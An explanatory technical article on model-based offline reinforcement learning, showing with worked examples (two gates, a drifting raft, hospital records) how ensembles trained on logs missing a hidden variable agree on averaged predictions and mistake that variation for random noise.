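# Hidden state variables and mistaken noise in learned dynamics ensembles

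## Learned dynamics models, ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A dynamics model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For example, it might predict where a robot arm will be a tenth of a second after a motor command, or what a patient's blood pressure will be an hour after a dose. Engineers often train such models on recorded data and then use them to work out how to act well. Since any learned model is wrong somewhere, a common precaution is to train several, called an ensemble, and distrust the predictions on which they differ. This precaution can fail when the records leave out something that affects what happens next, because every model learns from the same incomplete data. The models may then agree closely on a wrong prediction, while the variation caused by the missing quantity is mistaken for random noise. The problem matters most in offline reinforcement learning,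 where people rely on recorded data alone.

### Learning to act from a log

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent chooses actions by following a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Each action leads to a new situation and a number called the reward, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it has only a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes, and it tries nothing out until training is over. A hospital, for example, cannot let a program experiment on its patients, but it has years of records. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) gives healthcare and industrial automation as fields where exploratory actions need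 an expert's oversight, and autonomous driving and recommendation systems as fields that already have large logs.

The log is a list of transitions, each containing a state, the action taken in it, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the logged actions, whether a doctor, an older controller or a mixture of several.

Model-based offline reinforcement learning has two steps, which Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) describe in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The first step uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a dynamics model to the logged transitions. The second trains the policy on rollouts, which are trajectories simulated with that model. Each rollout starts from a state in the log. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the next step starts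 from the predicted state. The rollout stops after a few steps, and its transitions are added to a store of synthetic data used to train the policy.

Learned dynamics models are attractive because they learn from every transition, even where rewards are rare, and may make reasonable predictions for actions that the behaviour policy seldom took. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took an existing model-based algorithm, designed for agents that can gather new data, and ran it on a log from a simulated running animal. It scored 47.3 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, while a standard algorithm without a model scored −2.4 on the same log.

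### States, observations and the Markov property

The usual mathematical description of the problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition distribution $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, the sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, in which later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" refers to one property of the transition distribution:

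$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction.

In a video game where the player moves a bat to meet a ball, the Markov property holds if the state contains the positions of both and the ball's velocity, because the ball's earlier path isn't needed to predict what happens next. A single frame shows only the positions, so the player has to infer whether the ball is moving left or right from something else, such as the previous frame. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same example to illustrate a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the underlying process still has the Markov property but the agent receives only part of the state, or a noisy version of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the fully observed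 process as the special case in which the observation and the state are the same.

The observed state is the part of the state that the log records and the model receives. A hidden variable is an unrecorded quantity that affects the next observed state or the reward. In the game, the ball's velocity is a hidden variable that changes with every bounce. A hidden variable can also be constant. For example, the game might fix the ball's weight at the start of each level and never display it. Murphy calls a process with a hidden static parameter like this a contextual process. In either case, the agent can partly compensate for the missing information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that planning with hidden states requires memory, and possibly reasoning about how likely each hidden state is.

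Much of the work on model-based offline reinforcement learning assumes a fully observed process. The models in *MOPO* and *MOReL* are Markov models, meaning that they take in only the current state and action. Whether the Markov property holds for a given log depends on what its makers chose to measure as much as on the environment. Adding enough information to the state, if need be the entire past, can always restore the property, but the log may not contain that information.

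### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A search for the policy with the highest predicted return under a dynamics model can select a policy because it is good or because the model overrates it. Selecting overrated policies is usually called model exploitation, and the problem grows as the search widens. For example, if ten policies are each really worth 100 and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest predicted return will average about 115. With a thousand such policies, it will average about 132, although each is still worth only 100. The errors of a real model are not independent, and a training algorithm follows gradients instead of drawing policies at random, which probably leads it to overrated policies sooner.

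Errors too small to notice in a single step can matter a good deal over many. Kidambi and colleagues bound the damage in terms of the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the model's next-state distribution is everywhere within $\alpha$ of the real one, and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then, leaving aside errors about the starting state, the predicted return exceeds the real one by at most

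$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this comes to $19.8\,R_{\max}$, while no policy can earn more than $100\,R_{\max}$. This is a worst-case figure, but most people's models will have a per-step error larger than one in a thousand.

The same researchers also observed exploitation directly. They learned a model from a log, trained a policy in it without safeguards, and measured the policy's performance in the real environment (itself a simulator of walking and running bodies) throughout training. At first the policy did about as well as some published offline methods. After a few hundred steps of policy improvement, its real performance dropped quickly on three of the four tasks. The model stayed the same throughout, so the only change was further optimisation of the policy.

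An agent that can act in the world can correct this by trying the overrated action. The result is worse than predicted, and the transition joins the data for the next round of model training. Yu and colleagues stress that this correction is unavailable in the offline setting. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* about errors in estimated values, which build up when no new data can remove them. Training also tends to move the policy away from what the log covers well, because improving on the behaviour policy requires acting differently from it.

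### Probabilistic ensembles

A safeguard requires an estimate of how reliable each prediction is, which usually comes from a probabilistic ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method for neural networks in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) then built it into a planning algorithm.

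An ordinary network for predicting a number outputs its best guess and trains on squared error. Each member of a probabilistic ensemble outputs two numbers for every quantity it predicts, a mean $\mu(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(s,a)$, which together describe a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Training is by maximum likelihood: the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the logged next states become as probable as possible under these distributions. For a single quantity this means minimising, over all logged transitions, the sum of

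$$\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(s,a) + \frac{\big(s'-\mu(s,a)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(s,a)} .$$

The second term penalizes errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The first term penalizes large variances, so the network cannot keep reducing its loss by widening every prediction. Suppose the log contains the same state and action many times. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best $\mu$ is the average of the recorded next states, and the best $\sigma^2$ is their average squared distance from that mean. The variance output therefore learns the scatter in the log, whatever its source.

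A single network's variance is of little use far from the data because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it can take arbitrary values for unfamiliar inputs. This is one reason to train several networks. The members of the ensemble share a design but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. In Chua's version, each also gets its own resampled copy of the log, though Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, since each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct data points. Ensembles are small, with five members in both groups' work, four in *MOReL*, and seven in Kim and Sreenath's *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training brings the members' predictions closer together where the log has plenty of data, but the predictions still differ where it has little, because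 the members started from different weights.

To combine $M$ members one treats their Gaussians as an equal mixture. Write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the members' means. The variance of the mixture then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma_*^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m-\bar\mu\big)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}} .$$

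Suppose five models of the ball game predict that the ball will move 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 pixels, each with a variance of 4. The average variance is 4, the variance of the means is 0.4, and the total variance is 4.4.

The first term is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, and the second as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the modeller's lack of knowledge. On this reading, the five models have learned the game well and the ball is erratic. Chua and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data, while the randomness of the system remains. The split is plain arithmetic, but this interpretation of its two terms is disputed, so neutral names are useful: learned variance for the spread that each member predicts, and disagreement for the spread between the members' predictions.

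On a simulated running task, Chua's algorithm, which uses an ensemble of this kind, needed an eighth of the data that a leading model-free method needed to perform comparably. When the group compared types of model, probabilistic ensembles did best on every task but the simplest, ahead of single probabilistic networks and ensembles without a variance output.

### Subtracting the doubt from the reward

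An uncertainty penalty puts such a measure to use. In place of the predicted reward $\hat r(s,a)$, the policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is some estimate of the model's unreliability at that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A policy can still profit from an error in the model, but only if the error brings in more than the penalty takes away.

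*MOPO* supplied the theory in 2020. The argument begins with an identity: the gap between a policy's predicted return and its real one equals $\gamma$ times the discounted sum, along the model's rollouts, of the amounts by which the model misjudges the value of the next state. Nobody can compute those amounts, because they involve the real value function. They cannot, however, exceed a constant $c$ times the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as that distance for every state and action, and set $\lambda = \gamma c$. Each step then loses at least as much reward as the model could have added by mistake, and the penalised return becomes a lower bound on the real one. A policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises it satisfies

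$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi}\,\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\},$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the discounted total of $u$ along the policy's rollouts. In particular, $\hat\pi$ should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better, provided that $u$ is small where the log has plenty of data.

This all depends on $u$ being large enough, and Yu and colleagues say openly that they cannot guarantee this. In their experiments, $u$ is a heuristic built from the members' learned variances, and the user chooses $\lambda$, which should be larger if $u$ underestimates the true error. *MOReL*, published at about the same time, instead uses a hard threshold, treating a state-action pair as unknown if the disagreement between members exceeds it. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy cannot leave and which yields a large negative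 reward. The soft penalty has the advantage that a policy may take a few steps where the model is uncertain and then come back.

Both methods worked. *MOPO*'s average score beat that of the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 benchmark logs, in one case by 63.3 to 9.7. But the results varied widely from run to run, and on the twelfth log the penalty cut the score from 56.0 to 23.7. *MOReL* had the best published result in 12 of 20 comparisons, and its policies' returns in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded their returns in the real environment. However, Benechehab and colleagues point out that the simulators behind most such benchmarks are deterministic, so all of a model's error there counts as epistemic. Those benchmarks can hardly show whether a penalty confuses noise with something else.

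*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes $\hat r - \lambda u$ as the common way to balance predicted reward against uncertainty, but it argues against keeping $\lambda$ fixed. In its experiments, the most optimistic policy adapted best to a changed task, while the most pessimistic did best on the original one. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also lists penalties on the spread of an ensemble's predictions as typical of existing methods. It explains that people trust these penalties because prediction error and epistemic uncertainty usually rise together outside the logged data.

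Researchers have doubted the measure for as long as the method has existed. Levine and colleagues observed in 2020 that offline learning needs better uncertainty estimates than exploration does, because an exploring agent only needs good behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers, while an offline agent needs to know how far to trust each estimate. Benechehab and colleagues got better results from a single well-calibrated model than from an ensemble. Kim and Sreenath tested the measure more directly by comparing disagreement with actual error over simulated rollouts of the running task. In the first ten steps the error grew from about 0.03 to 0.14 while disagreement changed only modestly, and the correlation between the two was 0.31. A score based on how closely the recent part of a rollout resembled parts of the log reached a correlation of 0.94.

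A penalty on disagreement relies on the members disagreeing wherever the model is wrong. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusual in stating this assumption. It says that models tend to give different predictions for transitions on which the data contain little information, and similar predictions where the data contain enough. This is reasonable when the log's only flaw is that it is too small. But the members take the same inputs and learn from the same records by minimising the same loss, so they will all share any error that comes from the records. For example, if each record shows only a single frame of a game, it omits the ball's velocity. Training on a million more such frames will make the members' predictions more alike, but no better at showing which way the ball will go.

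## Working out what the ensemble learns when a variable is missing

A short derivation shows what an ensemble learns to predict about the ball's next position when it is given only single frames of the game. Every member approaches the same average over the possible values of the hidden variable, weighted by how often each value occurs in the log, so the members agree.

### The limit of maximum-likelihood training

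Let $o$ be the observed state, $h$ the hidden variable, $a$ the action and $o'$ the next observed state. Suppose the pair $(o,h)$ has the Markov property, so no other variable is missing. Each member of the ensemble assigns a probability $q(o' \mid o,a)$ to each possible next observed state, and training minimises the average of $-\log q(o' \mid o,a)$ over the logged data.

Consider all the logged transitions that start from a particular $o$ with a particular $a$. In a large log, some fraction $p_b(o' \mid o,a)$ of them end in $o'$, where the subscript $b$ stands for the behaviour policy. The average loss on these transitions is

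$$-\sum_{o'} p_b(o' \mid o,a)\,\log q(o' \mid o,a) \;=\; H(p_b) + \mathrm{KL}(p_b \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, the entropy of $p_b$, depends only on the log, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $q$ equals $p_b$ and positive otherwise. Training therefore moves $q$ towards $p_b$. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result for classification, where the best possible predictor under this loss is the true distribution of the outcome given the inputs. A different loss is unlikely to help, because *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) notes that every strictly proper scoring rule, which includes most losses used for probabilistic prediction, has its only minimum at that same distribution.

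The inputs here are $o$ and $a$ alone. To see what this does to the prediction, split the logged transitions by the value that $h$ had at the time:

$$p_b(o' \mid o,a) \;=\; \sum_h \; p_b(h \mid o,a)\; p(o' \mid o,h,a).$$

The last factor, $p(o' \mid o,h,a)$, is the environment's probability of moving to $o'$ when the full situation is known. It has no subscript because it doesn't depend on who chose the action. The other factor, $p_b(h \mid o,a)$, is a weight. It is the fraction of times the hidden variable was $h$ when someone took action $a$ in observed state $o$ in the log. The result is the averaged transition, which Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) also derive in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* and call the context-marginalized transition model. They point out that the log determines this average but not the separate transition distributions behind it. A learned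 reward is an average with the same weights.

The derivation assumes plenty of data, a network flexible enough to represent $p_b$, and training that finds the minimum. Real training falls short on all three, but these shortfalls do not cause the problem, because a larger log, a larger network or a better optimiser would bring the member closer to the average.

The averaging matters more when the environment's behavior depends more strongly on $h$. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that receives only a coarse version of the state, so that several real states look the same to it. They prove that an agent gathering its own data can still learn to act nearly as well as possible if the states it confuses have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to each observed next state. The guaranteed performance falls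 as these differences grow, and roughly with the square of the planning horizon. If an outcome is certain under one value of $h$ and impossible under another, the guaranteed performance is too low to be useful.

### The weights come from the log

It would be convenient if the weights were a fact about the world, such as the share of all patients who are frail. In general they are not. By Bayes' rule,

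$$p_b(h \mid o,a) \;\propto\; p_b(h \mid o)\;\pi_b(a \mid o,h),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. If doctors chose treatments partly by a frailty that they never wrote down, the weights would differ from one treatment to another. If the logged actions ignored $h$, the second factor cancels and only $p_b(h \mid o)$ remains. But this still depends on how the patients, or whatever the log describes, came to be in state $o$.

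Suppose half of the patients who arrive in a critical condition are frail, but the hospital's log records only that they are critical. Everyone gets the same treatment. Each hour, a robust patient who is still critical recovers with probability 0.8 and a frail one with probability 0.2, however long they have been critical. Half of all patients recover in the first hour. Of those who remain critical, 80% are frail, so the recovery rate in the second hour is only 0.32. In the third hour, about 94% of the remaining patients are frail and the rate is 0.24. A Markov model will therefore learn a recovery rate of 0.50 from a log of first hours, but about 0.40 from a log of the first three.

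Starre and colleagues give an example with only one action, so the choice of actions cannot matter. Two hidden states are both observed as A. From the first, the process moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From the second, these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to the first hidden state and C to the second. If the process starts in the first hidden state, the chance of moving from A to B is 0.6 on the first visit to A and 0.52 on the second. Continuing their calculation shows that it approaches 0.5. What a model learns about A therefore depends on the length of the logged episodes.

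The same researchers also show what a model that simply counts transitions converges to, even when successive samples in the log are not independent. After $N$ visits to an observed state and action, the counted frequencies are close to an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent was in each. With two observed states and 10,000 visits, the chance of a total discrepancy above 0.1 is less than 2 in 100,000 under their bound. The bound covers only the distance to the log's average, which may still be far from the behaviour of any one hidden state.

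The weights also come from the behaviour policy. A new policy will usually reach $o$ by other routes and may encounter the hidden values in different proportions. If it does, the averaged transition will not even be the correct average for that policy.

### Two gates that produce the same data

The smallest useful example has one observed state, one action and two possible results. An agent stands in front of a shut gate and pushes it, and the log records whether the gate opened. If the gate opens, it swings shut before the next push.

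The fixed gate has a lock whose setting, the hidden variable $h$, is not in the log. The setting stays the same throughout each episode. In half of all episodes the gate is unlocked and opens at every push, and in the other half it is locked and never opens. Someone who knew $h$ could predict the result of every push with certainty.

The random gate has a worn latch and no lock. Each push opens it with probability 1/2, independently of earlier pushes. The example assumes that no further measurement would improve the prediction.

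Now take a log of 10,000 episodes from each gate, with a single push per episode. For the fixed gate, the averaged transition gives

$$p_b(\text{open} \mid \text{push}) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12,$$

and for the random gate the probability is 1/2 by definition. The match goes further than this one number. Each episode of the fixed gate has its own lock setting, independent of the others, so the log is a series of 10,000 independent fair coin tosses. The log of the random gate is too. Any particular sequence of results has a probability of $2^{-10000}$ with either gate, so the two data distributions are identical.

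Each member of an ensemble will learn a probability of about 0.5 from either log. If each trains on its own resampled copy, as in the method of Chua and colleagues, the fraction of opened gates will vary from copy to copy with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005 .$$

One member may learn 0.497 and another 0.504. With open counted as 1 and shut as 0, the variance between their predictions is about 0.000025, while each member predicts a variance of 0.25 for the outcome.

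### Why the members agree

In this simple case, disagreement is the learned variance divided by the number of transitions, so it doesn't depend on where the variation came from. As with the frames of the ball game, more data makes the members agree more closely on the average but doesn't reduce the learned variance. With a million episodes, the members would typically differ from their average by 0.0005 instead of 0.005, while the learned variance would still be 0.25.

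Exploration researchers have deliberately used this behaviour. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) rewards an agent for going where five learned models disagree. An older approach rewards the agent for going where a single model predicts badly, but that agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random pictures, which it will never learn to predict. Rewarding disagreement avoids this problem because, given enough samples, every model learns the mean of the random outcomes and the spread between their predictions drops. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) relies on the same effect and states that the members' predictions should become identical once the agent has explored the whole environment.

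Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of some digit from 2 to 9. The prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however much data the models had, but the models' disagreement fell to almost zero for both digits. This is the right result for exploration, since a random choice of digit leaves nothing more to learn. Suppose instead that an unrecorded dial had determined which image followed each 1, with its settings varying independently and in the same proportions. The models would have received the same kind of data and agreed just as closely, even though they had not learned how the dial determined the next image.

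They discuss a similar case, a robot handling a bunch of keys, where each key's movement isn't inherently random but is extremely hard to predict. They list both difficulty and inherent randomness as possible sources of the variation that the models average out. An exploring agent that stops investigating the keys only misses a chance to learn, but an offline agent that treats the models' agreement as evidence of reliability may act on their predictions.

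Without resampling, every member sees the same fraction of opened gates, so only the random initialisation and the order of the data can make members differ. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles of this kind capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in the optimisation, and that this part appears to be the largest. Jiménez and colleagues call this part procedural uncertainty, distinguish it from data uncertainty, which comes from the sample of training data, and argue that existing methods never represent both fully. Even a method that did would measure only how much the prediction varies with the training run and the sample of episodes, and for the gates it hardly varies with either.

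Disagreement is less certain to fall with the square root of the sample size in large neural networks. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recall a theorem that the spread of plausible models can shrink at this rate even when all of them are wrong, but add that neural networks violate some of its assumptions. In their own small language models, the spread between random starts changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. Disagreement in a large dynamics ensemble may therefore level off instead of vanishing. The remaining disagreement would still come from the random starts, and there is no reason to expect more of it at a gate with a hidden lock than at one with a worn latch.

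Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also describe the general problem, of which this is an extreme case. They divide a model's avoidable error into a part that disagreement can reveal and a part that it can't, because all members share it. *DEUP* and *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) criticize spread-based measures on similar grounds. These works are mainly concerned with misspecification, where no model of the chosen type can represent the true distribution of the outcome given the inputs. The gates are harder to detect, because a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right given the inputs. *DEUP* proposes measuring epistemic uncertainty by how much worse a model does than the best predictor with the same inputs, and for the fixed gate that difference is zero.

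### A drift that averages to nothing

When the predicted quantity is continuous, the averaged prediction can be a value that almost never occurs. Suppose a raft drifts along a long channel, and the log records its position once a minute but not the direction of the current, $h$. This direction is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and stays the same for a whole episode. In each step, the position changes by $h$ metres plus random noise $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action has no effect.

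Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, deal with realistic cases of this kind, such as a load of unknown mass, a slippery surface or a weakened motor. Each stays fixed throughout a task and affects every movement without appearing in the observations. Like many others, they train Gaussian networks to predict the change in state instead of the next state itself, so consider the change $\Delta = o' - o$. Its variance splits into a part that remains when $h$ is known and a part that comes from $h$:

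$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}_{0.01} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{1.00} = 1.01 .$$

With 10,000 one-step episodes whose starting positions are independent of the current, a member that outputs a single Gaussian will learn a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1.01. The members' means will vary by about $\sqrt{1.01/10{,}000} \approx 0.01$ metres. The water is calm, and 99% of the learned variance comes from the unrecorded current, but the usual interpretation of these results would be that the water is very rough and the ensemble has learned the channel almost perfectly.

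The Gaussian also has the wrong shape. Real changes cluster tightly around $+1$ and $-1$, so the raft moves less than half a metre in only about 3 steps out of 10 million. The member predicts such small movements with a probability of 38%, and its most likely outcome is that the raft stays where it is. Chua and colleagues warned that a Gaussian is a reasonable choice only if the randomness has a single peak.

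Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, found the same pattern in a test problem with two likely outcomes. A Gaussian with a learned variance got the mean and variance right, but its prediction fell between the two peaks. They also tried a Bayesian network, which represents a range of plausible models, with its predicted variance held fixed. Its epistemic uncertainty vanished wherever there was data, because it had identified the mean correctly. Their practical example is a car approaching a lane split, where a network that learns the average of the drivers' steering will crash between the two lanes.

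A more flexible output distribution would correct the shape of the prediction. Cervera and colleagues used normalizing flows, networks that can represent almost any distribution, and these recovered both peaks. A raft model built this way would predict $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which is the correct averaged transition, but its output would still not show which way the current runs. In the driving example, the missing information is the driver's destination, and Cervera and colleagues observe that the car would need a navigation system to choose a lane.

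The raft is another example of how much the learned model depends on the way the log was collected. Suppose every raft starts at position 0 and the log covers ten steps. A raft reaches position 5 only if its current runs in that direction, so a flexible model will learn, with small variance, that rafts at position 5 move on to 6. This prediction is accurate for the log, but it will be wrong half the time for new rafts placed at position 5.

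Long episodes also cause a statistical problem. If the 10,000 steps come from 100 episodes of 100 steps each, with starting positions again spread along the channel, the log contains only 100 independent values of $h$. The average change in such a log will typically differ from zero by about 0.1. Ensemble members trained on resampled individual transitions will still differ by only about 0.01 in their estimates of this average, so their disagreement understates even the ordinary sampling error by a factor of ten.

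### What single transitions cannot show

No method, ensemble or otherwise, can use a log of single pushes to tell the two gates apart. Disagreement, learned variance, error on held-out episodes and any measure not yet invented are all functions of that log, perhaps with some random numbers added. Because the two gates produce logs with identical distributions, the results have identical distributions too. A test that correctly reported a hidden lock in 95% of logs from the fixed gate would also report one in 95% of logs from the random gate.

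In particular, checking the model's probabilities against new single pushes doesn't help, because a prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both gates, meaning that the event happens as often as the model predicts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about language. A model that always predicts each word at its overall frequency is fully calibrated, even though it uses none of the information in the context.

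Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use two beliefs about a coin to show why scoring predictions of single outcomes is not enough. The first belief is that each toss is independent and lands heads with probability 2/3. The second is that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, so no score for single tosses can distinguish them. But the first belief gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1/3. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend scoring predictions of several outcomes together.

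A log with several pushes per episode would thus contain the evidence that single pushes lack. But a Markov model's training loss is a sum of one term per transition, and each term has the same expected value for both gates. The usual training procedure also shuffles the transitions, which discards the record of which pushes belonged to the same episode.

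## Deciding whether the unexplained variation is noise or ignorance

An ensemble trained on single pushes of the fixed gate has a learned variance of 0.25 and almost no disagreement between its members. On the usual reading, nearly all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. That seems wrong, because anyone who had looked at the lock could predict the gate perfectly. But researchers don't agree on what "aleatoric" means. Some define it relative to the inputs the model receives, which makes the reading correct. Others think a division into two kinds of uncertainty cannot describe a case like this.

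### The label depends on the inputs

The engineering paper *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options as well as on the world. Someone who cannot examine the lock could reasonably call the fixed gate's variation aleatory, while a locksmith would call it epistemic.

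In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the distinction by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the second. They then divide a learner's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$ of the outcome $y$ given the inputs $x$, which remains even if the learner finds this distribution exactly. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between the true distribution and the best predictor that the chosen type of model can represent. Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between that predictor and the one that training produced. They count the last two as epistemic.

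At the fixed gate, both gaps are tiny. A network can easily represent a probability of 0.5, and 10,000 episodes bring its estimate to within about 0.005 of that. By this definition, nearly all of the 0.25 variance is aleatoric and the ensemble's output is correct.

However, the definition takes the inputs as given, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that changing them can change whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic. In their example, two classes of points overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has two, so the second feature removes uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric. They conclude that the distinction is not absolute, and add that extra inputs generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

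The gates show both effects. Suppose the log of the random gate also recorded each gate's colour, which is red for half of them and blue for the rest and makes no difference to the outcome. The learned variance would stay at 0.25, but a flexible model would have to estimate two probabilities from 5,000 episodes each, so the variance between members trained on resampled logs would double from 0.000025 to 0.00005. If the log of the fixed gate recorded the lock setting, the learned variance would fall to zero. Any rise in epistemic uncertainty would be brief, because a handful of episodes is enough to learn what each setting does.

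In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) allow for such cases by saying only that extra inputs typically increase epistemic uncertainty, especially if they are not very useful. They give a house's location as a useful input, since it helps predict whether the house will sell within a month when price and floor area leave much unexplained. They add that extra inputs lower aleatoric uncertainty only on average. For example, a 1,000-square-foot flat priced at $10 million will almost certainly not sell within a month, but learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the chance closer to one half.

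*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gives an example very close to the fixed gate. It considers predicting how far different cars will travel on a highway in a certain time, using data that omit their speed. Suppose half of the cars drive at 80 km/h and half at 120 km/h. In half an hour they cover 40 or 60 km, so a model without the speed will learn a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 10 km. Sedlmeier and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric, because no amount of such data can explain the variation. If the data did include speed, but every car so far had driven at the same speed, they would call the uncertainty about other speeds epistemic, because further data could resolve it. In both cases the modeller lacks evidence about how speed affects distance, but the label depends on whether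 the log records speed.

Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, use the opposite label for the same kind of omission. They predict how efficiently Google's computing clusters will run, and they reserve "aleatoric" for the randomness that would remain if the predictor received the full state of the world. Whatever comes from seeing only part of that state is epistemic. If $x$ is the full state and $\phi(x)$ the part that the model receives, the law of total variance gives

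$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \phi(x)) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\,\big|\,\phi(x)\big]}_{\text{randomness given the full state}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\,\big|\,\phi(x)\big)}_{\text{effect of the missing part}} .$$

For the fixed gate the two terms are 0 and 0.25, and for the random gate they are 0.25 and 0. Most people would probably want this answer, but nobody can calculate it from the log, because both terms on the right require $x$. Akhauri and colleagues give a quantity that can be calculated from the log, by grouping test examples with identical recorded features and averaging the variance of the outcome within each group. It estimates the lowest mean squared error that any predictor using those features could achieve, and it is 0.25 for both gates.

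The two usages describe the same facts, but a modeller who calls variation aleatoric because the inputs are incomplete may then treat it as irreducible because of that label. Heiss and colleagues avoid this mistake by prescribing more observations to reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per observation to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Akhauri and colleagues' results suggest that adding features can help a good deal. They gave their model long text descriptions of each cluster, including details that are hard to fit into a fixed-length list of numbers, and its squared error was up to 100 times lower than that of methods using such lists. Some of that improvement presumably came from information that the older methods had left out.

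### Bias that looks like noise

High learned variance with little disagreement can also arise when the log contains all the necessary inputs but the model fits the data badly. Jiménez and colleagues argue that this error belongs to epistemic uncertainty and that existing estimators miss it. They split a model's expected loss into the noise in the true distribution, the bias, and the variance. Here, bias is the distance between the true distribution and the average prediction over many possible data sets and training runs, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Disagreement measures only this scatter, so it misses the bias.

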